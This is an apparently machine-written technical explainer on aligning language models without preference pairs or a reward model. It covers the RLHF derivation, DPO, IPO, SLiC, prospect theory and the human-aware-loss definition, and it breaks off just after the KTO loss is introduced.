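# Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and other ways to align language models without preference pairs or a reward model

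## Reward-model RLHF and how a direct loss replaces it

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on human feedback that labels each answer desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived it from prospect theory, a psychological model of how people perceive gains and losses. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to score well with that network. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removed the reward model in 2023 and trained the language model directly on people's choices between two answers. KTO and several related methods also train directly on human judgments, but they don't need those paired comparisons.

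RLHF is now one of several techniques developers use to shape a model after its initial training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as the core around which the others, including direct losses, developed. The direct losses are hard to follow without understanding RLHF, because DPO comes from solving the RLHF problem analytically and KTO reuses a quantity from that solution.

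### From raw text to a reward model

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but this is a different skill from answering a question well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which became the standard recipe.

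RLHF starts with supervised finetuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the finetuned model stays frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Another copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$, continues training. Both assign a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

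Contractors next ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Each pair records a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. These preferences are noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

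To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works like a chess rating. Every answer has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

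Equal scores give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that estimates these scores, usually the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot fix the absolute level of reward on any prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rewards as "identifiable only up to prompt-dependent shifts". Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The missing level is a technicality in RLHF,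 but it causes most of the difficulty in learning from single labels.

### Expected reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this divergence. The reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range, so without the penalty the policy will learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto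 one high-scoring answer per prompt.

Gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because the policy generates answers by sampling discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. The usual solution is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A value network estimates the expected score, and PPO raises the probability of answers that score higher than expected, using clipping to limit how far the policy moves in one step. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

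Using reward-model RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT whose answers their labelers preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the method was cumbersome to run. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that the value and reward networks may each be about as large as the policy, that they usually stay in memory throughout training, and that sampling inside the training loop makes every step slow. With the frozen reference model, training the policy takes four networks.

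### The best policy, written down

The objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before anyone applied it to preference data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

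The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The product is not a probability distribution, since it need not sum to one over all answers. Dividing by its sum repairs that, and the repaired distribution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

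In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its exponentiated reward.

A toy case makes the normaliser $Z(x)$ less mysterious. Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, and $\beta = 1$.

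| Answer | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{\text{reward}}$ | $\pi^*$ | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.53 | 0.973 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.29 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.5 | −1 | 0.184 | 0.18 | −1.027 |

The fourth column sums to 1.028, which is $Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ is 0.027. Each log ratio in the last column equals the reward minus 0.027. Answer B has a reward of zero but still loses a little probability because the reference model's average answer, weighted this way, is slightly better than B.

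Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an expected reward of −0.3 and no KL penalty, for a total of −0.3. Putting all the probability on A gives a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61, which is worse than not training at all. The policy in the table scores 0.027. This equals $\log Z(x)$ because $\beta \log Z(x)$ is always the highest total that any policy can reach on the prompt. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the three probabilities become 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. At $\beta = 5$ they stay close to the reference model's probabilities, at 0.26, 0.31 and 0.43.

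The sum for $Z(x)$ is easy with three answers. But a real model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands and may write hundreds of tokens, so there are far too many possible answers to sum over. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation. For years, the closed form therefore had little practical use.

### DPO reads the formula backwards

The trick in DPO is to stop asking which policy a given reward leads to and ask which reward a given policy would be optimal for. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the log ratio of the best policy, that is, the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the answer $y$. Taking logarithms of the closed form and rearranging gives

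$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is simple to compute because it needs only the probability that each of two models assigns to the answer. The second term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is intractable. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers, and this term cancels when both answers belong to the same prompt. In the toy case, the rewards of A and C differ by 2, and so do their log ratios, 0.973 and −1.027, so the 0.027 doesn't need to be computed.

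Putting the trainable policy where $\pi^*$ stood, so that its own log ratio $\rho_\theta$ replaces $\rho^*$, and asking that it make the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times the log ratio in place of the score. Training no longer needs a reward network, a value network or sampling, and becomes a classification problem on a fixed set of pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the implied reward. At the start, the policy and reference model are identical, so every implied reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight then shrinks toward zero for pairs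 the policy orders correctly and grows for pairs it orders incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Writing the reward as a log ratio loses no generality, so long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function then has an equivalent one equal to $\beta$ times the log ratio of some policy to the reference model. The two differ only by a constant for each prompt, so they lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. In the toy case, the equivalent reward function has values 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027, and its normaliser is exactly 1.

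The equivalence between DPO and RLHF is therefore exact only at their ideal optima, and the two can differ when data are finite. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) stresses that the DPO loss contains no explicit KL term, so a sufficiently flexible policy can put probability on answers that the reference model would never write, and a fixed set of pairs does not reveal the problem. The paper also criticizes RLHF. The pull towards the reference model should fade as feedback accumulates, but any $\beta$ above zero keeps distorting what the policy learns from the data. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the pull, but the best policy then gives one fixed answer to each prompt. So matching the RLHF optimum seems to be a useful property for a loss but a poor definition of success.

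### IPO and SLiC

One weakness of DPO appears when all raters prefer the same answer. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which everyone prefers the first answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite gap in reward. The best policy then gives the second answer zero probability for every value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. Unanimous pairs are common in real data sets. Even if only 80% of people would prefer the first answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one rater is always unanimous.

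In principle, RLHF has the same problem with infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that in practice the reward model underfits and never reaches the extreme scores, which happens to protect the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their own proposal, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log odds of winning a comparison, and on that scale going from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the plain probability of winning, minus the usual KL penalty, and needs no Bradley-Terry assumption. Worked through for a set of pairs, it becomes a squared error in the same log ratios:

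$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The loss is smallest when the gap between the two log ratios is exactly $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises if the gap widens further.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, with a finite target, a policy can fit a pair perfectly and still favour the wrong answer if the reference model favours it strongly enough. In the toy case, the reference model gives C two and a half times the probability of A. With $\tau = 1$ the target gap is 0.5, and a policy that hits it still gives A only about two thirds of the probability of C. A smaller $\tau$ would fix this pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, also controls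 only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, not how far each probability strays from the reference model's, so dividing both probabilities by ten changes neither loss.

SLiC-HF, the method of Zhao and colleagues (the letters stand for sequence likelihood calibration), came out in the same month as DPO and uses a hinge:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}|x)$$

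Once the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the other by the margin $\delta$, the first term is zero and the pair has no further effect. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the policy to imitate a target answer, which keeps it near the SFT model without a frozen copy in memory. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on pairs written by other models, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without settling. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between those answers and the ones their own model would write, which is a risk for any loss that uses a fixed data set.

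Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, put all three losses into one formula. Let $z$ be the gap between the two log ratios times a constant. Then the losses differ only in the curve they apply to $z$. (For SLiC this takes a small liberty, since the original hinge has no reference model in it, and it leaves out the imitation term.)

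| Loss | Curve | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |

DPO's loss always falls a little further as the gap widens, SLiC's stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and IPO's rises if the gap grows too wide. All three losses depend on a difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out.

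### What feedback costs, and what a single label leaves out

Preference pairs are mathematically convenient but awkward to collect, because each pair requires two answers to the same prompt and someone, normally a paid rater, to read both.

| Kind of feedback | One record | What it takes to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Two answers to one prompt and the choice between them | Two samples, and a rater who reads both |
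| Binary label | One answer, desirable or undesirable | A click from a user, or a rater's yes or no |
| Score | One answer and a number | Cheap where a program can do the grading; slow and inconsistent where people must |
| Ranked list | Several answers to one prompt, in order | The longest single task for a rater, but many pairs from each |

The argument for preference pairs is that people are better at comparing answers than at grading them. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives the example of a summary, which is hard to grade because its quality mixes coherence, faithfulness and conciseness in no fixed proportion, whereas a program can often grade computer code automatically. Zhao and colleagues had raters compare summaries for the same reason, and they also measured how much pairs help a machine judge. They trained one judge on whole pairs and another on the same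 pairs split into single answers marked good or bad. The judge trained on whole pairs matched held-out human choices 73.2% of the time, and the other matched them 71.3% of the time. The difference is small, but the split labels still came from people who had seen both answers, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up has seen only one.

Ranking a list of responses gives more comparison pairs for the same rating time, but pairs from one list are strongly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together in one training step.

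The argument for single labels is that they can be collected in greater volume than preference pairs. Richemond and colleagues argue that users leave thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks at a scale paid raters cannot match, and that pairs will get harder to judge as models improve and both answers are good. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise designed KTO in the expectation that more data would make up for a weaker signal. Neither paper's argument depends on a measured price per label, and the saving surely varies with who does the labelling.

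A loss on single labels has to account for $\log Z(x)$, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. In the toy prompt, answer A has a reward of 1, and the best policy gives it a log ratio of 0.973, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.53. Suppose that on a second prompt the reference model already gives probability 0.8 to an answer with reward 1 and 0.2 to an answer with reward 0. Here $\log Z(x)$ is 0.865, so the best policy's log ratio for the good answer is only 0.135, and its probability rises from 0.80 to 0.92. Both good answers would get the same thumbs-up, but a loss that aimed for a log ratio of 0.5 on both would stop too early on the first prompt and require an impossible probability of 1.32 on the second.

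A label on one answer can guide the policy only relative to a baseline for that prompt, which the label does not supply. Every loss for unpaired feedback must get the baseline from somewhere else. KTO substitutes an estimated average, and other methods train a network to predict the baseline.

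## Prospect theory and the definition of a human-aware loss

Labeling a single answer requires a baseline, as does judging a sum of money. An employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and gets $3,000 will probably see it as a loss, although she is richer than she was the day before. Prospect theory is the best-known account of this kind of judgment. Ethayarajh and colleagues first used it to explain why DPO and PPO work, and then built KTO on it. They claim that both earlier methods already weigh answers somewhat as people weigh gains and losses, although nobody designed them to.

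### The value function

In expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, a person values each outcome by the total wealth it would leave her with, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest sum. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory*, argued in 1979 that people's actual choices do not fit this account. Their alternative starts from a reference point $z_0$, often the person's current position. Outcomes above it are gains, outcomes below it are losses, and a value function turns each gain or loss into felt value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function this form, where $d$ is the outcome minus $z_0$:

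$$v(d) = d^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain } (d \ge 0), \qquad v(d) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss } (d < 0)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly sensitivity fades with distance from the reference point. When it is below 1, going from $100 to $200 feels like a smaller change than going from nothing to $100, and the same holds for losses. The curve is therefore concave for gains, which makes a sure gain more attractive than a gamble with the same average, and convex for losses, which makes a gamble more attractive than a sure loss. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. At $\lambda = 2$, losing $100 hurts twice as much as winning $100 pleases. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out because users never see a language model's whole distribution over answers.)

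Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two numbers from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble and a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. Fitting the curve to each student separately gave a median $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25. The students earned $25 whatever they chose, though Tversky and Kahneman report that paying people according to their choices had made little difference in similar experiments.

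To see what these numbers do, take a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.8 and costs $100 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is $60. With the reference point at zero, winning has a value of $100^{0.88} = 57.5$, and losing has a value of $-2.25 \times 57.5 = -129.5$. Multiplying by the plain probabilities gives

$$0.8 \times 57.5 - 0.2 \times 129.5 = 20.1$$

The sure amount with the same value is $20.1^{1/0.88}$, or about $30, so the value function halves the worth of the gamble. Nearly all of the drop comes from loss aversion, since the gamble would still be worth $56 with $\lambda = 1$ and the same exponent.

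The case for a reference point doesn't depend on the fitted numbers. In one problem, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The median student wanted the second gamble's prize to be $62 larger to make up for its extra $30 loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, which removed the possibility of a loss, and the median student wanted only $29 more to offset the same $30 difference. A theory based on final wealth has trouble explaining why adding $70 should matter so much.

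### How strong and how general is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 was a rough estimate. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested would accept an even chance of losing $100 if they could win about $202, but the median curve, used without decision weights, requires a possible win of $251. Tversky and Kahneman were cautious about their estimates because fitting a particular formula tests the theory and the formula together.

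Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. They put the mean $\lambda$ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs correlated substantially with the estimates.

Earlier meta-analyses, reported in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), found less loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) estimated a coefficient of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries with gains and losses. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Depending on the estimate, the gamble above is worth $30 (Tversky and Kahneman's value), $36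 (the mean found by Brown and colleagues) or $49 (1.31).

Loss aversion therefore seems to be real on average, but weaker than the famous estimate. It is less clear how general it is. The narrow interval is for the mean across studies, so it is little help in judging how much people or situations differ, and the mean could be near 2 even if many people weren't loss-averse at all. Individual measurements are also noisy. When the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment priced the same gambles in successive sessions, the two sets of prices correlated at 0.55 on average. A developer who wants a loss function shaped like human judgment can therefore copy its broad shape, but no exact curve fits everybody.

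### The definition

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply prospect theory to language models by replacing the dollar amount with the log ratio $\rho_\theta$. An answer that training has made more likely, like A in the toy case, counts as money won, and one that training has made less likely, like C, counts as money lost. Multiplying the log ratio by a positive factor $l(y)$ gives the implied reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\rho_\theta(x,y)$.

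The reference point is the average implied reward over some distribution $Q$ of other answers to the prompt, and the human value of an answer is

$$v\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

where $v$ must never decrease and must be concave for gains. A training loss is a human-aware loss, or HALO, if one can write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)\Big] + C$$

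Here $D$ is the feedback data, $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data, and each $a_{x,y}$ is +1 or −1. For a good answer $a_{x,y}$ is −1, so that lowering the loss raises the value. Only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

The definition is less restrictive than prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't require the curve to be convex for losses, because Kahneman and Tversky found a minority of people who avoid risk for losses as well as gains. They list loss aversion among the salient qualities of a value function but don't require it, so a curve that weights gains and losses equally, or gains more heavily, can qualify.

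### DPO and PPO-Clip

DPO meets the definition with the rejected answer as its reference point. Set $l(y) = \beta$, let $v$ be $\log\sigma$, and let $Q$ put all its probability on $y_l$. The human value of the preferred answer is then

$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and a minus sign turns this into the DPO loss. There is one wrinkle, which is that $Q$ should depend only on the prompt, while the rejected answer varies from pair to pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues solve it by treating the rejected answer as part of the prompt. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios of A, B and C are 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. Answer B is therefore a gain of 1 if the rejected answer is C and a loss of 1 if the rejected answer is A, much as the same bonus can please one employee and disappoint another.

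PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, takes more work because it has no obvious reference point. Its loss applies to single tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(qA,\;\mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better a token turned out than expected. The ratio $q$ is the policy's probability for the token divided by the probability from an earlier copy of the policy, which serves as the reference model in the proof. Clipping removes the incentive to push $q$ above $1+\epsilon$ when $A$ is positive or below $1-\epsilon$ when $A$ is negative.

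Since $\log q$ is a log ratio, the loss already has an implied reward, and the proof needs only a distribution $Q$ under which the log ratio averages zero. The log ratio's average under the policy is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and its average under the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Some mixture of the two distributions must therefore give an average of exactly zero. If the three answers in the toy case were three possible next tokens, the two averages would be 0.323 and −0.327, and a mixture of 50.3% policy and 49.7% reference model would give an average of zero.

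With the reference point at zero, the value function for a token with positive advantage can only be $A\min(e^z, 1+\epsilon)$, where $z = \log q$. The table compares this function, with $A = 1$, to DPO's curve and the curve from Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates. Each curve is shifted to equal zero at the reference point.

| Value function | $z=-3$ | $z=-1$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
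| Tversky and Kahneman's medians | −5.92 | −2.25 | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| DPO | −2.36 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| PPO-Clip, $q$ clipped at 1.2 | −0.95 | −0.63 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PPO-Clip, $q$ clipped at 4 | −0.95 | −0.63 | 1.72 | 3.00 |

DPO's curve has a kind of loss aversion that grows with distance from the reference point. Its ratio of losses to gains is close to 1 for tiny changes, 1.6 at a distance of 1 and 3.7 at a distance of 3, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's ratio is 2.25 at every size. DPO's curve is also concave for losses, where the median person's curve is convex.

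PPO-Clip with its usual narrow clip is loss-averse too, but with a clip at 4, gains outweigh losses. The definition also requires the curve to be concave for gains, whereas $e^z$ bends upwards until the clip flattens it. At a clip of 1.2 the upward bend ends at $z = 0.18$ and hardly matters, but at 4 it continues to $z = 1.39$. For tokens with negative advantage, the clip is on the other side and the curve bends upwards over the whole range of gains. PPO-Clip seems to fit the definition only if one reads the concavity condition loosely.

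### Why SLiC and conditional SFT fall outside

When the same model serves as both policy and reference model, every log ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model is used. Any loss that fails this check can be ruled out. DPO passes, since its loss in this case is $\log 2$ for any model.

Conditional SFT fails this check. In training, the developer attaches a marker for "good" or "bad" to each answer and has the model imitate all of them. In use, the developer supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from there. The loss is the ordinary imitation loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, with the marker included in the text. Rewriting it with the log ratio gives

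$$-\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = -\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y) - \big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]\Big)$$

so the term in square brackets would have to be the reference point. But a reference point is the same for all answers to a prompt, and this term isn't. In the toy case it is 1.61 for answer A, 1.20 for B and 0.69 for C. Only a reference model that gave every answer the same probability would make the terms equal.

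SLiC, the hinge loss from Zhao and colleagues, has the same problem. Its imitation term fails for the reason just given. Its hinge term compares the policy's raw probabilities, so the gap in log ratios at which it reaches zero depends on the reference model. With a margin of 1 in the toy case, that gap is 1.92 for preferring A to C and 0.08 for the opposite preference. An earlier draft of the proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues used a looser definition that allowed the reward to be a raw log-probability, and under that definition the hinge term alone counted as human-aware.

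### The experiment

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared these four methods on seven models from 2023: Pythia at 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama at 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained every model on the same mixture of three public preference data sets, Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 judged whether a model's answer to a test prompt was more helpful, harmless and concise than the answer SFT would have used as its target. People had written many of those targets, so a win rate of 50% was hard to reach.

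This comparison used an offline version of PPO rather than the usual online one, training the policy without generating new answers or using a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave every preferred answer in the data a reward of +1 and every rejected answer a reward of −1, then applied the PPO-Clip loss to these answers. They kept the reference model fixed and clipped the probability ratio at 0.25 and 4 instead of the usual 0.8 and 1.2. They also added a KL penalty and a separate three-layer network to estimate values.

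DPO and offline PPO matched or beat SLiC and conditional SFT on all seven models. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only on the two Llama models with at least 13 billion parameters. Those were also the only models to reach a 50% win rate, and only with DPO or offline PPO. On the four models with up to 7 billion parameters, no method improved much on SFT alone, so comparisons on those models were unlikely to reveal differences between the methods.

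Offline PPO with made-up rewards did as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, where it did clearly worse. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings. Still, its results on the other models are perhaps the experiment's most useful finding, because they suggest that a simple good-or-bad signal can align a model fairly well without a learned reward. They don't show that unpaired labels are enough, since people produced these labels by comparing two answers.

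### Does resembling people explain the results?

In the slides for the talk *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, Ethayarajh says that the best-performing alignment losses "capture key cognitive biases in human decision-making". The paper says only that the success of methods like DPO over plain imitation can "partly be ascribed" to their being human-aware. Even this weaker claim goes further than the experiment can support.

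One problem with the definition is that it classifies losses by their formulas, and different formulas can train the same model. Consider the loss $-\mathbb{E}[\rho_\theta(x,y)]$, which raises the log ratio of every answer in the data. Its value function is a straight line, which counts as concave, and the mixture from the PPO proof gives a reference point of zero, so it is a human-aware loss. But it differs from the SFT loss only by the average of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, which is constant because the reference model is frozen. The two losses therefore have the same gradient at every step and produce identical models, even though the SFT loss isn't human-aware. The same argument works for conditional SFT. If conditional SFT does worse than DPO, the reason can't be that it fails the definition, because one can rewrite its loss to meet the definition without changing the training.

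The definition does exclude some losses for a substantive reason. A value function must never decrease, but IPO's curve turns down once the gap between the two log ratios passes its target. The experiment did not include IPO, so it does not show whether losses excluded for this reason produce worse models.

The comparison was also two methods against two, and the pairs differ in several ways. DPO and offline PPO both measure the policy against a frozen reference model inside the loss, while SLiC and conditional SFT don't. Conditional SFT never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer, since it imitates good and bad answers alike under different markers. Offline PPO had a KL penalty and a value network. SLiC ran with a simplified imitation term that was trained on the SFT data, whereas Zhao and colleagues had used answers sampled from the reference model.

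The training settings may also have biased the result. Unless they said otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran every method with DPO's default learning rate and optimiser to keep the comparison even, but they report in the same paper that KTO does best at 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate. A rate that suits DPO can work badly for another loss, and this may have made SLiC and conditional SFT perform worse.

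The success of DPO's curve also has a simpler explanation. The function $\log\sigma$ is the log-likelihood in any logistic regression. A spam filter trained that way has the same concave curve and puts the same extra weight on its worst mistakes, though loss aversion plays no role in classifying email. Subtracting a baseline removes the term $\log Z(x)$ that a log ratio can't capture. Flattening the curve for large gains gives little weight to examples the policy already handles. These are good reasons to use such a curve even if the people giving feedback were perfectly rational.

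Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a better test by changing only the curve in KTO. When they replaced its S-shaped curve with a straight line, the model's score on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. So the shape of the curve can matter a lot. But the straight-line version still meets the definition of a human-aware loss, so this result is evidence against treating membership in that class as what matters.

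### From dollars to log ratios

Even if human-aware losses did work better as a group, that would be weak evidence that the psychology explains why. Tversky and Kahneman measured how people value amounts of money they can see, such as a $100 win, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer can't see that one model gives it twice the probability another does.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue for the link by noting that, at the optimum of the RLHF objective, $\beta$ times the log ratio equals the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A curve over log ratios is then also a curve over how much people like the answers. But this holds only at the optimum. At the start of training every log ratio is zero, so a helpful answer and an insult count as equally good. During training, the log ratio mostly reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

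Length causes another mismatch. An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so tiny changes can add up to a large "gain" in a long answer. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, the answer's log ratio is about 2. A reader would probably not notice any difference, but with $\beta = 1$ a log ratio of 2 is most of the way to saturation on DPO's curve. The factor $l(y)$ in the definition could correct for length, but DPO sets it to $\beta$ for every answer.

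Ethayarajh and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is hard to say whether being human-aware is useful, because the losses inside and outside the class are so diverse, and that no human-aware loss is best in every setting. They chose the word "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, which engineers design around the limits of a chip, and they say they don't mean to suggest that a simple loss fully captures human behaviour. In his slides, Ethayarajh lists as an open problem what a value function for language, health or finance would look like, given that the existing one comes from monetary gambles. He also asks whether the choice of loss matters once there is enough data.

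## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization step by step

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to be a human-aware loss. Its curve is shaped more like Kahneman and Tversky's than DPO's is, and its reference point doesn't require a second answer to the same prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

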